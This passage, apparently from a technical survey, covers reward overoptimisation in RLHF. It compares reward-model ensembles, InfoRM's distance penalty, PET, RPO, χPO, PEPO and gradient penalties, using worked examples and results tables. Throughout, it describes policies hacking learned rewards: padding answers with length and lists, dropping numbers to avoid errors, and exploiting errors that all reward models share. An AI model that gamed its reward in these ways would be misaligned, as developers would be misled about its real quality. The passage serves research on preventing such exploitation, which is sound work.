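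The decline requires either occasional very large errors in the proxy or systematic ones that the policy can learn to exploit. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of an answer's true quality, a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. When quality and error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of half a point of real improvement.

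In these experiments, the KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, much like stopping early, but it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Mean, minimum and variance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of $k$ reward models:

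- **Mean:** the average score, with no penalty for disagreement.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average score minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 1 and a fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, the minimum is 1, and the variance is 4, so the uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda=0.5$ is $2 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0$. If all five models give another answer 1.8, it scores 1.8 under all three rules. The first answer ranks higher only under the mean, which the fifth model's high score pulls up.

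The team used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and five reward models with 44 million each. The reward models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, with different random seeds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version, the team reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

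With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher with clean labels and about 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the gold score's zero point, which is arbitrary for a model fitted to comparisons. A clearer difference is that, with noisy labels, the gold score still declined under the mean but not under the two pessimistic rules.

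With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline, but removed it only when combined with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.01$. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of $\beta=0.2$ to remove the decline, and its final score was much lower. Penalising disagreement therefore let the policy move further from its starting point without getting worse.

With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20 per cent under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This suggests that training on the mean moved the policy towards answers that some of the models overrated.

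Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single model with three output layers. This model achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate models. However, the three outputs share the rest of the network, so they are likely to share many of its errors.

### When every model makes the same mistake

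Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much reward models' errors overlap. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the sample of text as well. They then trained five reward models per task from each language model, again varying only the seed. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summarising Reddit posts averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

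Despite this similar accuracy, two models with different pretraining usually picked different answers as the best of 16. Models with the same pretraining tended to share overestimates: when one picked an answer, the others scored it higher than models with different pretraining did. An ensemble whose members all start from one pretrained model, like that of Coste and colleagues, misses many of these errors.

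When a single reward model selected summaries by best-of-$n$ sampling, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting model's in 85.3 per cent of cases. Selecting by the plain mean of an ensemble's scores raised this to 87.3 per cent when the members shared pretraining and 90 per cent when they were pretrained separately. Rules that penalise disagreement did slightly better in some tests with smaller models, but the mean was usually the best or close to it. Using more varied models therefore mattered more than penalising their disagreement.

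Separate pretraining did not prevent reward exploitation either. Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that all members of an ensemble rewarded:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

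The team's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline answers but underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the runs share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical error is then 0.71 for one model, 0.55 for the average of five and 0.50 for the average of infinitely many. Disagreement between the models reflects only the individual part.

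Models from different developers can also share weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, using as the reward the average judgement of four language models from different families, including the model in training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising. The experiment used a plain average, so it does not show how a penalty for disagreement would have performed.

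Coste and colleagues reported more encouraging results, perhaps partly because they evaluated policies with a gold model. If the gold model overrates long answers or lists, these count as improvements. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues detected more reward hacking with a separate language model not trained on the preference data than with a reward model trained on that data. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues stopped PPO after 3,000 steps, which may have been too early for some declines to appear.

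Shared errors can also make disagreement a poor guide to which answers need labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding by Gleave and Irving that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected shared pretraining was the cause.

### One formula for all three rules

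Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the worst case and the uncertainty-weighted rule all follow from one formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each model's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but has to pay for the change:

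$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

To find the minimum, let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define the distribution $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which gives more probability to low rewards. For any $Q$, writing out the KL divergences gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log C$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, and the effective reward is

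$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose two models score an answer 1 and 3. At $\beta=1$, the adversary gives the lower score a probability of 88 per cent, which reduces the expected reward to 1.24. Adding the penalty of 0.33 for changing the probabilities gives an effective reward of 1.57, between the minimum score of 1 and the mean of 2. The table compares the formula with the uncertainty-weighted rule at $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

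| $\beta$ | Formula | Uncertainty-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | −3.00 |

As $\beta$ grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks, the change costs almost nothing, and the formula approaches the minimum. The link to the uncertainty-weighted rule comes from expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$:

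$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\dots$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the scores and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. If the scores are normally distributed, all later terms are zero, so the uncertainty-weighted rule is exact with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. The rule can be far off when there are only two possible scores and $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives −3, although neither model scored the answer below 1.

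Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still recommend the uncertainty-weighted rule as the default for small ensembles, because a few models are not enough to estimate the later terms. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent with five models. They compute the variance by dividing by one less than the number of models, which doubles it in the two-model example and lowers the result at $\beta=1$ from 1.5 to 1.0.

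The recommended $\lambda$ is very different from the values that worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ in at least one of their PPO experiments with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.01$, while the theory gives $\lambda=50$ for that penalty. The formula itself fits their results better. With five models and $\beta=0.01$, its value is at most 0.016 above the lowest of their reward estimates, so it is almost the same as the worst-case rule, which also worked well for them.

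Uncertainty alone does not justify two choices in the derivation: assuming an adversary, and using the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues share $\beta$ for simplicity. They show that a standard Bayesian treatment without an adversary gives $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is above the mean. In the example at $\beta=1$, this is 2.43, so uncertainty would make the answer more attractive. The argument for the pessimistic version is that policies exploit overestimates, but the paper has no experiments testing how well it prevents this exploitation.

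The models' scores must also share a zero point, which comparisons do not determine. Suppose model A scores two answers 1 and 2, and model B scores them 2 and 1, so the ensemble has no preference. Adding 10 to both of A's scores does not change how A ranks the answers. But the minimum now always comes from B, and the variance rises to about 20 for the first answer and 30 for the second, so both pessimistic rules prefer the first. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

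### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Some methods can lower the reward even where the models in an ensemble would agree. One of these, PET, trains a reward model against the answers it scores highest. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises answers unlike those the language model wrote before reinforcement learning.

Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short list of features. Training maximises

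$$I(S;Y)-c\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text of the answers, $S$ the features and $Y$ the recorded preference. The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ measures how much the features reveal about which answer people preferred. The second term measures what else they retain about the text, and $c$ sets how strongly training discourages it. The aim is to discard details such as length that do not themselves make an answer better. This can only work if the preferences separate the two. If annotators consistently choose longer answers, length predicts their choices and the features will probably keep it.

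The next step is to collect answers from the starting model and compute the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $V$ of their features. During reinforcement learning, an answer with features $s$ gets the reward

$$r(x,a)-\gamma\sqrt{(s-m)^\top V^{-1}(s-m)}$$

$\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an answer is relative to the normal variation of each feature. A deviation of 0.5 adds little to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but a lot if it is 0.1, because the deviation is then five standard deviations.

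This penalty has the same form as the one in pessimistic maximum likelihood, with the starting model's average features as the reference. Miao and colleagues report that it is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in InfoRM's feature space. However, $V$ comes from the starting model's unlabelled answers, whereas $\Sigma$ in pessimistic maximum likelihood comes from the labelled comparisons, which makes that penalty large where labels are scarce. Collecting more preferences therefore does not by itself reduce the penalty based on $V$. This penalty can lower the reward of a strange answer that every reward model scores highly, but it also lowers the reward of an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind.

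Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify answers that exploited the reward, such as repetitive or overcautious ones. These answers lay far from the starting model's answers in InfoRM's feature space. In an ordinary reward model's feature space, distant answers did not reliably exploit the reward, so adding the distance penalty to an existing reward model may not work.

The team then compared the resulting policies on four language models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Llama 2 7B, trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty, won and lost against the same model trained in other ways. The rest were ties.

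| Opponent | Helpfulness, won | Helpfulness, lost | Harmlessness, won | Harmlessness, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 59.8 | 10.9 | 65.8 | 6.4 |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 | 9.6 | 42.8 | 16.1 |
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9 | 13.6 | 57.2 | 10.5 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 45.5 | 16.7 | 51.3 | 14.9 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 50.3 | 15.9 | 56.5 | 10.8 |
| InfoRM without penalty | 28.2 | 24.2 | 39.2 | 16.3 |
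| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0 | 13.0 | 30.0 | 24.2 |

The reward model accounts for most of the lead over ensembles. InfoRM without the distance penalty beat the worst-case ensemble on helpfulness, winning 44.0 per cent of comparisons and losing 17.7. The distance penalty added little there but helped more on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still showed some reward exploitation. The KL penalty was also much more competitive on harmlessness than on helpfulness.

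The comparison apparently did not test the ensembles in their strongest form, because it lists them without the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues needed to stop the decline. GPT-4 both identified the exploitative answers and judged the final ones, so the experiments could miss any exploitation that GPT-4 does not recognise.

The distance can also warn of reward exploitation during training. Miao and colleagues measure the share of answers at distances that fewer than 1 per cent of the starting model's answers should reach. This share rose sharply when reward exploitation began. Measuring it requires no new preference labels, so developers can use it to decide when to stop training or how strong to make the penalty. In many of the robot experiments, researchers chose the penalty's strength using true returns.

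### How far a few preferences can go

These experiments mostly used tens of thousands of comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes through the same data did not. Coste and colleagues also varied the amount of data and found that ensembles added to the gains from more labels.

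Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement over the starting model is at most

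$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the limit set by the data is 2.3 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000. The two terms in the minimum are equal at a KL divergence of 2.6 with 600 comparisons and 8.7 with 300,000. In best-of-$n$ sampling, these correspond to choosing among about 34 answers and about 16,000.

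The limit applies to any way of using the comparisons, so in this theory a pessimistic penalty cannot help a learner beat it, though it could help the learner get closer to it. Real reward models may do better than the limit because they can generalise from one answer to similar ones, whereas the theory treats each answer's quality as unrelated to that of the others.

To test the prediction, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent. The two fit almost equally well, and both imply strongly diminishing returns. The good fit from 600 comparisons upwards suggests that the threshold of about 2,000 may not apply to newer models.

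However, the experiment is weaker evidence about small datasets than its range of dataset sizes suggests. Aouad and colleagues collected 300 comparisons for each prompt, so the smallest dataset, with 600 labels, covered only two prompts. A lab with 600 labels would normally spread them over many more prompts and might get a better reward model. The team did not test ensembles or distance penalties.

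*RewardUQ* (2026) systematically compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, including how their architecture and training affect the quality of those estimates. These comparisons can help a developer choose a model, but estimates that are reliable on ordinary answers may be unreliable on the answers a policy finds by optimising against the model. A lab with few preference labels therefore has good reason to keep the policy close to its starting point, whichever penalty it uses.

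## A reward model trained against its own best-scoring answers

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward model itself, whereas ensembles and distance penalties lower the scores of a finished one. Its method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), lowers the scores of the answers the model currently ranks highest, unless the recorded preferences support those scores. A policy can then train on the new reward without a KL penalty.

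### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from a base policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger $n$ makes it more likely that the sample includes an answer the reward model overrates. If 1 per cent of the base policy's answers are bad but outscore every good one, best-of-$n$ returns a bad answer to 47 per cent of prompts at $n=64$ and to 99 per cent at $n=512$.

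Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured such a decline with a 3-billion-parameter language model. Its accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at $n=512$. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

### From two players to one

PET looks for the reward function $r$ that minimises

$$\max_{\pi}\big(V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\lambda\,L(r)$$

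Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that $r$ gives to the answers of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy. The preference loss $L(r)$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the recorded preferences, where $p$ is the probability that $r$ assigns to each one. The weight $\lambda$ keeps $r$ fitted to these preferences.

As in FREEHAND, the policy maximises an objective that the reward function minimises. With neural networks, this usually means training both in turn, which tends to be unstable. PET avoids this by taking the maximum only over best-of-$n$ policies with the same base policy and the same $n$. These policies all have the same random draws and differ only in how they choose among them. For any $n$ answers, picking the one that $r$ scores highest gives the highest score under $r$, so best-of-$n$ with $r$ itself always attains the maximum, and only the minimisation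 over $r$ remains.

Training starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats four steps:

1. For each prompt in a batch, draw $n$ answers from the base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw one answer from the reference policy.
3. Compute the score of the kept answer minus that of the reference answer, and add $\lambda$ times the preference loss on a batch of comparisons.
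4. Adjust the reward model slightly to reduce this total.

Changing the reward model can also change which answer scores highest in step 1. Step 4 can omit this effect because the selection already maximises the score, so a small change in the selection has no first-order effect on the score.

### An example with one unfamiliar answer

Suppose annotators preferred answer A to the reference answer in 30 of 40 comparisons and never saw answer B. If the reference answer scores 0, the best-fitting score for A is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. The ordinary reward model happens to give B a score of 2.0, so best-of-$n$ returns B whenever B is among the $n$ samples.

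| Answer | Comparisons with the reference | Ordinary score | Score after PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0 | 0 |
| A | won 30 of 40 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| B | none | 2.0 | 0 or lower |

Lowering B's score does not affect the preference loss, because no comparison involves B. Training therefore lowers the score until B no longer outscores A. Draws that contain B but not A then lower the score further, until B no longer outscores the reference answer.

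Lowering A's score makes the recorded preferences less probable. If $\lambda=10$, as in the experiments, and A appears in nearly every draw, the two effects balance when $10\,(0.75-p)=1$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that annotators prefer A. This gives $p=0.65$ and a score of 0.62 for A. The preference loss rises only from 0.562 to 0.586, and A now ranks first.

The drop in A's score depends on what share of the dataset consists of comparisons with A. If that share were 40 per cent or less, the same calculation would lower A's score to the reference answer's. A neural network also cannot adjust each score separately, so lowering B's score may change the scores of similar answers.

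PET removes only the overestimates that the comparisons do not support. If the annotators share a bias towards longer answers, PET, like InfoRM, would probably keep much of it.

### The guarantee and a gap in its proof

The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, PET's best-of-$n$ policy then falls short of any other best-of-$n$ policy $\pi$ with the same base and the same $n$ by at most

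$$\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)}{4}\sqrt{\frac{6\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the reward class. $C$ is FREEHAND's coverage coefficient for $\pi$, which must be finite for $\pi$ but need not be finite for every other policy. When $C$ is large, doubling it multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 16, compared with four for FREEHAND. The theorem does not cover policies trained with PPO.

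The published proof is incomplete because it assumes the fitted reward is the worst case for the final policy, but PET minimises the score of a policy that changes with the reward. In the example, if every draw contained both A and B, training could stop with equal scores for A and B, and best-of-$n$ might still return B.

### Training without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human summaries. All policies and reward models were versions of Pythia with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged whether each generated summary was better than the human one.

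With $n=64$ during both PET and selection, best-of-$n$ with the PET reward won 39.2 per cent of comparisons against human summaries, compared with 32.0 per cent for the ordinary reward. The gain was 9.8 percentage points at $n=16$ and 2.6 at $n=128$. Summaries chosen with the ordinary reward were still improving as $n$ grew, so this test did not reach the decline in quality that PET should prevent.

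Training with PPO was a harder test. The table shows win rates (%) against human summaries.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| PET | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while training on the PET reward produced the best one. The best policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, and best-of-$n$ would need about $10^{50}$ answers per prompt to reach that divergence. Since this policy still performed best, a large divergence does not by itself mean that a policy is exploiting the reward.

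However, the ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost as well, at 40.2 per cent. The team lists only one strength for that penalty, 0.05, and a different strength might have matched PET's result. The experiment shows that PET can replace the KL penalty on this task, but gives little evidence that it is better.

The method of Yu, Wu and Block leaves the reward model unchanged and lowers scores only during selection. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each answer's score. At $n=512$, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. But choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward, reached 80.3 per cent on GSM8K and 22.1 per cent on BigBench-Hard, where the penalised score reached 11.0 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore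 came from preferring typical answers, which works well when the base policy is usually right.

### Pessimism in the policy's objective

Other methods build pessimism into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a worst-case objective like FREEHAND's and add a KL penalty. If the reward class meets a convexity condition, they can swap the order of the two optimisations. The best policy for any given reward then has a known formula, and the problem reduces to a single loss, which they call regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

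$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a^w\mid x)\big]$$

The second term, weighted by $c$, trains the policy to imitate the preferred answers $a^w$. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which answer a beat answer b, and nothing about a third answer, which is the worst of the three. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability, even if the third answer has a probability of one half. The imitation term prevents this by pushing the probability of a towards 1.

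RPO's guarantee requires the data to cover both the target policy and the policy that RPO imitates. In tests on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56 per cent of cases for one model and 54 per cent for the other. Each test had only 150 examples, so chance could explain these leads.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log\rho$ with $\rho+\log\rho$, where $\rho=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$ is the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model. This adds a penalty proportional to the average of $\rho$ over the policy's own answers, which is the chi-squared divergence up to constants.

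This average determines how much the reward model's accuracy can deteriorate. If the policy's average ratio is 100, the reward model's typical error on the policy's answers can be about ten times its error on the starting model's answers. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$, χPO limits the ratio to something on the order of 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

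A problem adapted from Huang and colleagues shows how DPO and χPO differ. The starting model gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, have a probability of 0.0005 each. All remaining answers are worth 0. About 14 per cent of datasets with 1,000 comparisons contain neither rare answer, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, DPO at $\beta=0.05$ gives the worthless rare answer a probability of 96 per cent, while χPO gives it about 0.5 per cent. Doubling $\beta$ reduces DPO's figure to 13 per cent, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder problem in which no value of $\beta$ works for DPO.

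χPO does not need RPO's convexity condition, which Huang and colleagues consider unrealistic for language models. They prove that DPO with an imitation term can fail without it. But χPO assumes that the starting model generated the answers in the comparisons, and its best rate requires choosing $\beta$ according to how well the data cover the unknown target policy.

In practice, the answers often come from other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. To handle such data, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, which does not require knowing who or what wrote the answers. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then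 gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns, apart from a correction for scale.

Suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.40, 0.01 and 0.59. The lower probability for each answer is 0.40, 0.01 and 0.10. Dividing these by their sum gives 78, 2 and 20 per cent, so the second answer almost disappears even though the first policy gave it 0.40.

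PEPO's guarantee applies only to problems small enough to treat every prompt and answer as a separate entry in a table. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of possible answers, and a language model has an enormous number of possible answers. Even for ten prompts with ten answers each, the theorem requires 35 policies for the pessimism condition to hold with 95 per cent confidence. In most of the experiments, two or three policies were enough to prevent a decline.

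### How much pessimism improved the policies

Xu and colleagues compared PET with these methods on TL;DR and on IMDB, where the policy has to continue a film review in a positive tone. They used about a quarter of the usual IMDB data. The table shows percentages averaged over two training runs. PET here means PPO on the PET reward without a KL penalty.

| Method | TL;DR, wins against human summaries | IMDB, positive sentiment | PET's win rate against it on TL;DR |
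|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.5 | 92.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 95.0 | 51.2 |
| RPO | 33.6 | 93.1 | 62.0 |
| χPO | 38.2 | 93.0 | 55.0 |
| PET | 41.4 | 96.1 | – |

PET had the highest averages, but its two IMDB runs scored 98.3 and about 93.9, on either side of DPO's average of 95.0. In direct comparisons on TL;DR, PET and DPO nearly tied.

The IMDB scores are exact because the same language model generated the preference labels and scored the results, but a policy could score well by repeating praise. TL;DR tests quality more broadly but depends on one judge. Both tasks are narrow, and all the TL;DR models were small, so the results do not show how PET would work for a general chatbot with varied prompts and longer answers.

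The benefit of pessimism is clearer when other settings are poor. Huang and colleagues compared χPO and DPO on TL;DR, with GPT-4o judging each method against a baseline. After one pass through the data at $\beta=0.05$, χPO won 56.5 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 per cent. After four passes, χPO won 48.0 per cent and DPO won 38.0 per cent. With one pass at $\beta=0.005$, χPO won 50.6 per cent and DPO won 14.7 per cent. This robustness is useful to a lab that cannot check its settings against new human judgements.

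Barla and colleagues report larger gains on UltraFeedback, where χPO's assumption about the source of the answers fails. On Llama 3.1 8B, PEPO won 76.1 per cent of comparisons against the initial model, χPO 70.7 and DPO with imitation 69.7. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4. These results are from each method's best training epoch, and PEPO's are from a faster version that combines the policies word by word, which the theorem does not cover.

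### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting model may not protect it from reward exploitation in later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three penalty strengths, then continued training each version on new answers scored by an ensemble of three reward models. The stronger the original penalty, the more reward exploitation reduced accuracy on GSM8K. With only three versions, chance would produce this order one time in six.

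Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty without estimating uncertainty. They argue that policies often exploit sharp peaks in the learned reward, where a small change in the policy changes its score a great deal. They therefore maximise

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

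where $J(\phi)$ is the average score of a policy with parameters $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared length of the gradient is large where the score is sensitive to small changes, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. To estimate its effect, the team computes the gradient at the current parameters and again at slightly shifted ones. In one maths experiment, this added 0.09 seconds to a training step in which generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

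The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models, in per cent. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers to general instructions. The GSM8K figures are accuracies after training in which either a small language model or a fixed rule checked the answers.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
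| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, fixed rule, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rule, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

A KL penalty prevented a collapse when a language model judged the 1.5B model's answers, but it did not help when a fixed rule checked them. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards. The gradient penalty did better in both cases, although these experiments did not compare it with a pessimistic reward such as PET.

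The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually between similar answers. The second assumption can fail in maths, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by one digit. The penalty also doesn't help where the learned reward is wrong but flat. If a reward model overrates all long answers by about the same amount, a policy can exploit the error by writing long answers and still have a small gradient.
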